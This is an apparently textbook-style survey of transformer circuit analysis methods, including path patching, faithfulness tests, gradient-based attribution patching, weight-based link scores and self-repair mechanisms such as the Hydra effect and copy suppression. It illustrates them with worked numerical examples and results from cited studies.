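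The largest early test used Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters and 80 layers of 64 heads. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied how the model picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice exam. Chinchilla scored 68%, while a version with 7 billion parameters scored 26%, about the same as guessing.

In one study of multiple-choice questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for 80% of the positive direct effects on the right letter. When all 45 were patched in from a question with a different answer, the model mostly gave that question's answer. Some of the heads attend from the last token to the right letter and copy it, much as the name movers copy "Mary".

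Head 18 in layer 24 had little direct effect on the answer but a very large total effect. To explain the difference, Lieberum and colleagues used path patching. They patched the head's output into the queries of the letter-copying heads and measured those heads' attention instead of the logits. Of all the heads tested this way, head 18 had the most consistent effect. It attends to the text of the right answer, and its output directs the later heads to the matching letter.

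The values of the letter-copying heads were harder to trace. They come from many MLPs, and the set of MLPs differs from head to head. Lieberum and colleagues describe this part of the analysis as preliminary and did not trace the circuit back to the question. They also couldn't explain why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. Path patching works at this scale, but it did not produce a complete circuit.

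### Testing many paths at once

A large effect on one link doesn't show how much of a behaviour that link explains. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, therefore extended the method to any set of paths. They rewrite the network so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The paths that are important under the hypothesis being tested get the original input, and the others get the second input. If the hypothesis is right, the output stays the same.

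proportion explained = 1 − (average change with the unimportant paths altered) / (average change with all the paths altered)

They applied this to two induction heads in a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, using ordinary web text. "All the paths" here means all the paths through those two heads. The textbook account claims that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on a previous-token head, and the value only on the token the head copies. Tested separately, these three claims explained 48.7%, 53.3% and 64.1% of the heads' effect, but together they explained only 28.2%.

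Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths step by step. Allowing for first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%. Letting the induction heads match up to three recent tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also tended to repeat earlier words regardless of what came before them, and including the paths for this raised it to 73.5%. The two-head mechanism is real, but on ordinary text it alone accounts for only slightly more than a quarter of what these heads contribute.

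### Freezing, responding and single paths

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, use a version of path patching that doesn't freeze any components. They alter the sender, let the change affect all later components, and record the receiver's output. They then repeat the original run, replacing only the receiver's output with the recorded one. This measures the sender's total effect through the receiver, including the part that reaches the receiver through other heads.

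Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, go the other way and isolate one complete path from input to output. If the path runs from A through B, the change that B passes on is

Δ_B = B(normal input + Δ_A) − B(normal input)

where Δ_A is the change in A's output. The next component on the path receives Δ_B and nothing else, and so on up to the logits. In the four-pass method, by contrast, everything after the receiver responds, so the score covers all the routes from the receiver to the output.

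A made-up network with heads A, B and C, in that order, shows how the scores can differ. The output is the sum of the values the heads write. A writes 2 on the original input and 0 on the second. B copies A's value, and C writes A's value minus B's.

| Measurement | A, B, C in the final run | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | |
| A to B, others frozen | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 0 |
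| A to C, others frozen | 2, 2, −2 | 2 | −2 |
| A to C, B responds | 2, 2, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Single path A → B → output | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Single path A → B → C → output | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | +2 |

C depends directly on A, which the frozen version detects. The total-effect version gives 0 because the change in B cancels the change in A before C writes anything. The frozen score for the link from A to B is also 0, because C offsets the loss in B. Only the single-path scores show that this 0 combines two opposing effects.

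The total-effect version can also suggest a direct link where there is none. If C copied B, the total-effect version would give −2 for A to C, while the frozen version would correctly give 0. Nguyen and colleagues therefore warn that the arrows in their diagrams represent causal dependence, not direct communication. They add that a score can't exceed the receiver's own influence on the output, which favours pairs with a strong receiver.

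Single paths are the most precise of the three, but there are far too many to test. GPT-2 small has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, because a path can pass through one of 12 heads or skip the layer at each of 12 layers. That count ignores MLPs, token positions and the choice of query, key or value. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend only the partial paths that score above a threshold. On IOI they recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit, but only 47.6% of the connections. On the MIB benchmark, where a lower score means a circuit is closer to the full model, their circuits scored 0.02 for GPT-2 small and 0.57 for the deeper Qwen2.5, not far below the 0.72 of random circuits.

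Every version of this experiment needs a control. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines cases where a suggested answer in the prompt changed a model's reply. Patching three early heads that attend to the suggestion reversed 17 of 76 such changes. Patching three random heads from the same part of the network reversed 10, but only 3 when the later heads that write the answer were frozen. The later heads therefore pass on the effects of many earlier heads, not just the three that attend to the suggestion.

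### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

After finding a circuit, Wang and colleagues tested it as a whole. F(M) is the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the average when the output of every head outside circuit C is replaced by its mean over sentences with three unrelated names. M∖K and C∖K are the model and the circuit with the outputs of a set of heads K also replaced in the same way.

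- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small, so the circuit performs like the model.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of heads in the circuit, so the two stay alike as heads disappear.
- **Minimality:** for every head v in the circuit, there is some set K for which removing v as well makes a clear difference to F(C∖K).

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a model has two identical sub-circuits, either of which is enough for the task. A researcher who finds only one has a perfectly faithful circuit. Removing that sub-circuit from both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit empty, but the model can still do the task with the other one.

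The IOI circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Tests in which K was a random set or a whole group of heads revealed no serious incompleteness. A search that built K one head at a time to maximize the incompleteness gap reached 3.09, almost the model's whole logit difference. The worst sets mixed heads from several groups, so it was hard to tell from them what the circuit was missing.

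Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's, but removing random sets or whole groups of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. A small faithfulness gap therefore doesn't mean that a circuit includes everything the model uses.

The minimality test required that removing each head change the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value for some choice of K. With the other three S-inhibition heads gone, removing 8.10 lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The test counted changes in either direction. With name movers 9.9 and 10.0 gone, removing the third, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this increase counted as evidence that the circuit needs 9.6.

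All three tests depend on how the experimenter removes heads. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven well-known circuit studies used the same method. The studies differed in whether they intervened on heads or single connections, which token positions they chose, and which replacement values they used. When Miller and colleagues re-evaluated the IOI circuit and two others, seemingly minor changes to the method often altered the faithfulness score considerably.

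Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by tracing connections but evaluated it by removing whole heads. In that test, every head in the circuit can still affect every later one, including through connections that the circuit diagram leaves out.

The direction of the test also matters. An experimenter can run the original input and replace everything outside the circuit, or run the second input and restore only the circuit. Miller and colleagues point out that restored heads can send their signal through connections outside the circuit, so the second approach may attribute the effects of those connections to the circuit.

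A faithfulness percentage can also overstate how well a circuit reproduces the full model's behavior. Without its two negative heads, the IOI circuit had a logit difference of 4.07, or 114% of the full model's. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score depends on the researcher's method as well as the circuit.

### The second input, the frozen heads and the sample

Path patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it continued with a number 88.1% of the time. When they patched head 5.6 or 6.1 with its output for a different number, this share stayed at about 88%. Adding noise to the heads' input instead lowered it to 82.5% and 83.9%. The two heads seem to help signal that a number should come next. Patching misses this effect because the signal is the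 same for both inputs.

The two IOI studies differ in a similar way. Wang and colleagues used a second sentence with three different names, so no name is repeated. Merullo and colleagues changed only the subject, from "Robert gave a ring to" to "Matthew gave a ring to", which still leaves one name occurring twice. A head that detects only that some name is repeated would produce the same output for both of Merullo's sentences and score zero.

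In the third pass, the receiver's input combines the sender's output for one sentence with the other heads' outputs for another, a combination that may not occur for any natural sentence. The MLPs are not held fixed, so an apparently direct link between two heads may depend on an MLP in between. Wang and colleagues did not trace the MLPs' role. The 26 heads can't do the task without them, however. Removing any single MLP after the first had little effect on the task, but removing all of those later MLPs lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name.

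Wang and colleagues averaged each link over more than 200 pairs of sentences, and Oh and Demberg used 100 prompts. Such averages can hide differences between inputs. When Lieberum and colleagues looked at 1,024 questions, the same component's effect varied widely, and nearly all 45 components had a negative total effect when the right answer was B. They had no explanation for this. Errors in opposite directions on different sentences can also cancel and leave a faithfulness gap of zero. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoid this by taking the absolute error on each input before averaging.

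More sentences also mean more runs. Testing all 9,504 pairs of heads in GPT-2 small through the query, key and value on 200 sentence pairs would take 5.7 million runs for the fourth pass alone. Tracing backwards from the output takes far fewer, because it tests only the heads that send to receivers that have already scored well. In the three-head example, though, that search would never reach C, because C writes 0 on both inputs and has no measurable effect on the output, even though A affects the output through it.

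## Estimating dependence without running every intervention

Tracing backwards from the output leaves most connections untested, but testing them all soon becomes impractical. In a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, patching each of the 1,024 heads on 200 sentence pairs takes 204,800 forward passes. The model also has 507,904 ways to pair a head with one in a later layer. Testing each of these connections separately through the later head's query, key and value on the same sentences would take about 305 million passes, counting only the last pass of each test. Testing single neurons could take even more passes, since Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, count 2.7 billion in Chinchilla on a text of 1,024 tokens, treating each neuron at each position as a separate component.

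Researchers therefore estimate most effects and run real interventions for only a short list of them. They compute these estimates from gradients, the model's weights or the activations of a single run.

### One gradient for every component

Let a be a component's output on the original input and a + δ its output on a second input. M is the output measure, such as the logit difference, with everything after the component free to respond. Patching measures M(a + δ) − M(a), which a Taylor expansion splits into terms:

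M(a + δ) − M(a) = ∇M(a) · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

The gradient ∇M(a) gives how fast M changes with each entry of a, and H, the matrix of second derivatives, gives how fast the gradient itself changes. Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, keeps only the first term:

estimated effect = ∇M(a) · δ

If δ is (0.5, −1) and the gradient is (2, 0.3), the estimate is 1 − 0.3 = 0.7.

Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients in training, gives ∇M for every component in one backward pass. One forward pass on each sentence in a pair gives δ for every component. For the 200 sentence pairs above, 400 forward and 200 backward passes replace the 204,800 forward passes. The gradient includes effects through all later components, so the method estimates the total effect.

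*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) extends this to the connections between components, or edges. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the score for a sender u and a receiver v as the change in the sender's output times the gradient for the receiver's input:

score(u → v) = δᵤ · ∂M/∂(input to v)

A receiver's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so the gradient at that input can be reused for every sender, and scoring each further pair takes only a dot product. Edge attribution patching then keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit.

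This doesn't work if M is the KL divergence from the intact model's predictions. That divergence is zero in the intact run and can't be negative, so the intact run is a minimum. The gradient there is zero, so every edge scores zero.

### A saturated softmax

A gradient describes the slope at one point, and patching may move a component far from that point. For example, the head that copies "Mary" and "John" raises each name's logit by 5 times its attention weight. Mary's attention score exceeds John's by 10, so the softmax gives Mary a weight of 0.99995 and the head adds almost exactly 5 to the logit difference. Patching the query puts Mary's score 2 below John's. Mary's weight falls to 0.12 and the head now adds −3.8, so the true effect of the patch is −8.8.

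At a lead of 10, however, the softmax is almost flat. The logit difference changes by only 0.00045 per unit of lead, so multiplying by −12 gives an estimate of −0.005.

Kramár and colleagues avoid the problem by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. In the example, the weight changes by −0.88 and the logit difference changes by 10 per unit of weight, which gives the right answer of −8.8. Correcting all queries and keys together takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the correction removed most cases where attribution patching had ranked an important part of a head far too low.

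Integrated gradients offer a more general solution, which is to average the gradient over the path between the two values:

effect = average of ∇M(a + tδ) · δ, for t from 0 to 1

This is exact when averaged over the whole path. In the example, five evenly spaced points (leads of 8.8, 6.4, 4, 1.6 and −0.8) already give −9.0.

Following a separate path for every head would again take many runs. EAP-IG, the version for edges, usually moves the whole input in steps from one sentence to the other, so all edges share the same few runs. But every other component also changes along the way, so the average is no longer exact for any single edge.

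### Effects that cancel

When self-repair nearly cancels a component's direct effect, a small error in a gradient estimate can cause a large relative error in the total effect. Suppose removing a component directly lowers the logit difference by 2.00, and later components respond by raising it 1.80, for a total effect of −0.20. If the gradient overestimates that response by 10%, at 1.98, the estimated total is −0.02, a tenth of the true value.

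Kramár and colleagues break up such cancellations by repeating the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution. They add up the absolute values of the estimates and divide by the number of layers minus one. If the model has 12 layers and the whole response comes from one of them, blocking that layer gives 2.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.02. The score is 2.20/11 = 0.20. It matches the size of the true effect only by coincidence, but it is no longer close to zero.

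AtP\* combines this step with the softmax correction. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, often on a single sentence pair. Averaging over many pairs reduced the benefit of blocking layers, because effects that cancel on one sentence often don't cancel on another. They therefore recommend using only the softmax correction for heads on a set of sentences, and plain attribution patching for MLP neurons.

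### Curvature in the rest of the network

The largest term that attribution patching drops is ½ δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activations and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output metric with respect to them. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, June 2026) traced most of the error to this term, which came mainly from nonlinearities in later layers. The curvature of a neuron's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that caused the error (r = 0.04), and using the neuron's curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%.

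Backpropagation can compute the missing term without building the whole matrix H, using roughly three times as much computation as an ordinary backward pass. Zhang and Wang add it either once or in five steps along the path. The table gives the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
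|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | |

Integrated gradients for each head separately would have taken about 25 GPU-days per task in Llama, so Zhang and Wang didn't run them there.

In Pythia-410M, the change was so large that a single correction overshot. The one-step correction also helps little with the saturated head, where the curvature is almost zero too at a lead of 10. There it only moves the estimate from −0.005 to −0.04.

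No method worked well on factual questions. Zhang and Wang altered those prompts with random tokens, which disturb the model more than swapping names does, but that alone doesn't explain the failure. They also used random tokens in a task about comparing numbers, where the five-step correction cut Llama's error from 19.5% to 6.5%.

### From accurate scores to good circuits

Accurate scores for single edges don't guarantee a good circuit. On the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues also compared circuits built from several kinds of score. These are the results for IOI (lower is better):

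| Source of the scores | GPT-2 small | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Edge attribution, one gradient | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Edge attribution, averaged between inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Attribution for whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 |

In Qwen, actual patching did worse than the method that approximates it. This may be because patching is so slow that Mueller and colleagues used fewer examples for it. Another possible reason is that patching tests each edge with all the others intact, whereas a circuit is what remains after the experimenter removes many edges together. Selecting whole components did poorly, partly because including a component counts as including all its outgoing edges.

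Newer results also support using averaged gradients rather than a single one. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) ranks heads and MLPs and scores the resulting circuits by how much of the full model's performance they reach, averaged over circuit sizes. On subject–verb agreement, a single gradient scored between 1.10 and 1.26, about the same as integrated gradients. On each of four arithmetic tasks it scored 0.14, while integrated gradients scored 0.91 to 1.20. The paper's own method, which learns the ranking by training, beat both on every task. It reached 3.29 on a set of school science questions. A score that far above 1 means the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the full model does, so they leave out components that work against it. The method is therefore good at finding helpful components, but its circuits don't faithfully reproduce the full model's behaviour.

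Attribution patching also agrees with real patching more closely in some models than in others. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (October 2026) compares the two methods in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. In GR00T N1.7, the estimated and measured effects had a correlation of 0.946. In π0.5, attribution patching estimated the largest positive effect for changing the direction named in an instruction, but real patching measured a negative effect. This comparison was of whole layers, where Kramár and colleagues expect gradients to do worse than on heads or neurons, because a larger change is more likely to have nonlinear effects.

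### Reading possible links from the weights

Elhage and colleagues' virtual weights show how far one head can read another's output. To compare pairs of heads, they turned such products of weight matrices into a single number, the composition score:

composition score = ‖W′W‖ / (‖W′‖ ‖W‖)

W is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices. For a link through the query or key, W′ is the product of the later head's query and key matrices, arranged to act on that side. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared entries. The calculation needs no input, so doing it once covers the whole model.

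The score depends heavily on the directions with the largest weights. Suppose a head writes along one direction with strength 10 and along another with strength 1. One later head reads the strong direction, and a second reads the weak one. Each also reads an unrelated direction just as strongly. The head that reads the strong direction scores 0.70 and the other scores 0.07, although each shares one direction with the head that writes.

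Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, ignore strength and measure only overlap:

projection kernel = Σ cos²θᵢ

The first angle, θ₁, is the smallest angle between any direction the earlier head writes to and any direction the later head reads from. The next is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. For heads in GPT-2 small, the sum can range from 0 to 64 and averages about 5.3 for random subspaces. In the example above, it is 1 for both later heads.

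Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and checked how well the top pairs picked out 36 heads with roles in the IOI circuit. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.25, the projection kernel scored 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The test is lenient because a pair of circuit heads counts as a success even if neither affects the other. The kernel recovered the link from S-inhibition head 8.10 to name mover 9.6. But it gave low values to links that Wang and colleagues had found by path patching, which run from the duplicate-token and induction heads to the keys of an S-inhibition head.

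Both measures leave out the MLPs and normalisation, and neither distinguishes token positions. They show which heads could communicate, but two heads with a large overlap may not communicate on a given sentence. Heads may also need very little overlap to communicate. *Talking Heads* (2024) examined one link into a query and one into a value, and found that each signal occupied only one or two dimensions of the residual stream.

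### Splitting an attention score into terms

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combine the weights with the activations from an actual sentence. A singular value decomposition of the product of a head's query and key matrices writes the attention score of token i for token j as a sum of 64 terms:

score(i, j) = Σₖ σₖ (xᵢ · uₖ)(vₖ · xⱼ)

Each term multiplies the amount of direction uₖ at the attending token by the amount of direction vₖ at the attended token and by the strength σₖ. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 8, 5, 1, −0.4 and −1.1, they would discard the last three, which sum to −0.5. In GPT-2 small, 20 or fewer terms usually remained, and often only two or three. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used many terms, as expected if it compares whole tokens, while previous-token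 head 4.11 mainly used one.

They then estimate an earlier head's contribution from its output o at token i, using only the terms they kept:

contribution = Σₖ √σₖ (uₖ · o)

The same formula with vₖ gives the contribution at token j. This filtering made head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, stand out from the many earlier heads that otherwise appeared to contribute to the name movers.

Franco and Crovella traced the IOI circuit from the three name movers on 256 sentences, using one forward pass per sentence and no second input. When they kept only the most frequent links, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit, and the trace contained 69% of that circuit's heads. Some of the traced heads that Wang and colleagues did not include may also belong to the IOI circuit. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds into heads 4.11 and 8.6.

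Franco and Crovella checked individual links by subtracting only the signal that one head sends another. This hardly altered the stream, whose cosine similarity with the original was generally above 0.999, but the logit difference fell for almost every link they tested. Adding the signal a second time raised it. These checks support the links in the trace but can't reveal links it missed. The trace also leaves out the MLPs and every case where a head gives no single token more than half its attention, and it explains why a head attends to a token but not what the head copies from it. A successor method, in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), builds a separate circuit for each prompt, with much less noise.

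### A score built from activations

The simplest estimates use only what each component writes during a normal run. In September 2026, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi proposed such a score for the heads of a classifier that detects prompt injection, meaning text written to make a language model ignore its instructions. They multiply three numbers:

influence = projection × head's share × layer's weight

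The projection is how far the head's output points towards "attack" rather than "harmless". The share measures how much the head contributes to its layer's attention output, and the layer's weight measures how much that layer changes the stream compared with the other layers.

As a check, they ranked heads by the combined score, the projection alone or the contribution alone, and removed the top six each time. They chose heads separately for correctly detected attacks and correctly passed harmless prompts. The table shows how far the F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, fell from about 0.912.

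| Heads chosen on | Combined score | Projection only | Contribution only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected attacks | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.007 |
| Passed harmless prompts | 0.009 | 0.015 | 0.009 |

Bouger and colleagues conclude that the combined score finds the most decision-critical heads, but on harmless prompts, removing heads chosen by the projection alone did more damage. Removing the heads with the highest combined scores for those prompts eliminated only nine of some 20,000 correct passes. They report no comparison with random heads. They suggest that other heads compensate, which is possible, but the score also omits any influence a head has through later components, so a head that matters only because a later head uses its output could score close to zero.

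### Which estimates to confirm

False alarms are easy to correct by patching the top-ranked components, but finding missed components this way would require patching every component. Kramár and colleagues therefore patch random subsets of the components that didn't make the short list. For each component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. This gives a statistical upper limit on the effects they may have missed, provided the effect of patching a subset is roughly the sum of its components' individual effects.

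Components just below the cutoff are worth testing if their gradient is unreliable. Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order estimate and flag a component if the ratio exceeds 0.3. The saturated head would be flagged with a ratio of 6.0, even though the one-step correction fails to repair its score. In a test on Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half, but also many whose estimates were sound. On IOI in GPT-2, head 4.11 has the seventh-largest true effect, but attribution patching ranked it 27th. Its ratio of 1.32 exceeded the threshold, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

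Measuring a few effects exactly can also improve the remaining estimates. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that the estimates for a single prompt tend to be wrong in the same direction. They patch a small representative sample, shift the remaining estimates by the sample's median error, and use the rest of their time to measure the effects with the largest estimates. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same time to measure only the effects with the largest estimates. Correcting average effects with errors from earlier prompts was riskier. It cut the error by 75% to 79% on factual questions but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

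Links inferred only from weights or recorded activations need testing by intervention, since neither measures how the output changes when a signal does. Even patching every component once would miss a backup head that writes nothing on either input, because its δ is zero.

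## Why later components offset a removal

Researchers detect backup heads by recording what every later component writes before and after a removal. These records show that compensation is common, but researchers still disagree about whether later components take over the removed component's function or merely stop counteracting its output.

### Measuring the response

After removing component Z, the experimenter measures again what every later component c adds directly to a token's logit, with the final normalisation frozen, and sums the changes:

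compensatory effect = Σ [ direct effect of c with Z removed − direct effect of c in the intact run ]

McGrath and colleagues used this sum in their study of the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, start from the output instead:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the removed head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Unlike the compensatory effect, this figure includes any change in the final normalisation. If the logit falls by more than 0.5, the self-repair is negative. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components work worse without the head. Both studies first subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the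 probabilities.

The term "self-repair" here covers damage to components only, and not recovery from corrupted input text, the subject of *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026).

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues removed the layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, one at a time, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They removed each layer by replacing its output with its output on 15 other prompts, then measured the logit of the token the intact model had ranked first. For most prompts and layers, the removal lowered this logit by less than the layer's direct effect. They had expected it to fall by at least that much, because removing a layer might also disrupt later ones.

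In the examples in "The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations", removing one attention layer made a single later attention layer contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. Many late MLPs lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and lowered it less after the removal.

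For each layer, McGrath and colleagues then fitted a straight line between the layer's direct effect on a prompt and the compensation that followed its removal. At layer 23 of 32, the line explained 92% of the variance. This figure measures how predictable the compensation was, while the slope of the line measures how large it was relative to the direct effect. The slope was below 1 at every layer past the 13th. At the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, later components restored about 70% of the loss. By layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs that lowered the top token less than before the removal, so the 92% figure, the study's best known, mostly doesn't describe heads taking over from other heads.

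Two toy models show why it is hard to tell an eraser from a backup. In both, a component x carries a signal u, and a later component f adds to it, so the output is x + f. If f is an eraser, it writes −x, whereas a backup writes nothing while x is intact and writes u when x is missing.

| | f, intact | Output, intact | f, x removed | Output, x removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | −u | 0 | 0 | 0 |
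| Self-repair | 0 | u | u | u |

In both models, removing x leaves the output unchanged and raises f by u, so neither the total effect nor the compensatory effect can distinguish them. The intact run distinguishes them because the eraser subtracts u there and the backup writes nothing.

Later components can offset a removal even in a model trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. DeepMind had trained this Chinchilla model without it, and the Hydra effect still appeared. Wang and colleagues had suggested dropout as the reason for the backup heads in GPT-2 small. That seemed plausible because a network that often loses parts in training should learn to work without them.

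### Single heads on ordinary text

Removing a whole attention layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore removed single heads from Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models on up to a million tokens of ordinary text. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but on average it was incomplete.

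This compensation also varied widely, even for the same head. On some tokens, later components made up for almost nothing, and on others they made up for more than the head had contributed, so removing it improved the prediction. Some heads with a sizeable direct effect showed no clear relation between that effect and the loss from removing them. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain the compensation, and they identified two that contribute.

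**Normalisation.** Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. Attention and the MLP run in parallel in that model, so no component comes after those heads, and only the final normalisation can respond. If S is the number the model divides the stream by in the intact run and S′ the number after the removal, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

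A head that supports the right token usually points in the same direction as most of the rest of the stream. Removing it shortens the stream vector, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up what remains. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is +0.20 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5.

For one head in Pythia-160M, this ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer of the same model could raise the right token's logit, even though the head had been increasing it.

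Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. They offer this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. Because the raw shares were so extreme, they capped each token's share between 0 and 100%. They point out that the 30% may partly mean that the normalisation effect exceeds the head's whole direct effect on 30% of tokens.

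**Erasure neurons.** If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in the last MLP layer often account for much of this offset. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most responsive neuron restored at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Most of the neurons that responded most strongly had been lowering the correct token's logit in the intact run.

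The responsible neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest responders on more than 16% of the tokens. Picking out the strongest responders also exaggerates their share of the response. About 40% of the layer's neurons changed a little, some up and some down, so the top few can add up to more than the layer's net response.

### Copy suppression

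The explanation is more complete for one attention head, because researchers know what it does on ordinary text as well as on a test task. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues had listed as a negative name mover. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" again because it is already in the text. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war".

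McDougall and colleagues tested how much of the head's work this covers by removing everything else it did. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that moment, and only the part of each output that lowered that token's logit. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text, measured by KL divergence. They didn't explain when the head acts strongly and when it acts weakly.

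This explains why a head in the IOI circuit works against the right answer, "Mary". The name appears earlier in the sentence, and the head lowers the probability of copied words whether or not they are right. On ordinary text this improves predictions, because models give copied words too much probability.

This suppression also produces self-repair without any backup heads. When an experimenter removes the name movers, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues removed all three name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise. Much of the rest came from backup heads, which had subtracted little before the removal and began to support "Mary" afterwards. Backup heads use a different mechanism, and an analysis of the weights suggested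 that it depends little on the direction for the predicted name.

In November 2026, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, turned this division into exact accounts for the IOI task:

loss at the output = direct contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − normalisation

Researchers zeroed the ten heads of GPT-2 XL that contributed most to naming the right person, and the rest of the model restored 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.32 came from copy-suppression heads subtracting less, 0.51 from all other heads and MLPs, and 0.14 from normalisation. The copy-suppression heads had subtracted only 0.41 logits in the intact model, so they could have restored at most that much by ceasing to subtract. However, the 0.51 is a net figure and may include MLP neurons that also just stopped subtracting.

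Self-repair on this task was much weaker in large models. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models after removing heads that contributed 0.5 logits in each. The 410-million-parameter model restored 0.55, more than it had lost, and the 12-billion-parameter model restored about 0.12. The copy-suppression heads subtract 1.1 logits in the intact small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model can recover less by reducing that suppression. Its backup response was also weaker. Size alone doesn't determine how much a model restores, since McGrath and colleagues measured 70% in a model of 7 billion parameters, though they removed whole layers and used factual prompts.

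Later components also compensate for partial damage. When Gupta and colleagues crudely rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54. The heads were still running, so later components must respond to a weakened signal as well as a missing one.

### Compensation as a fixed slope

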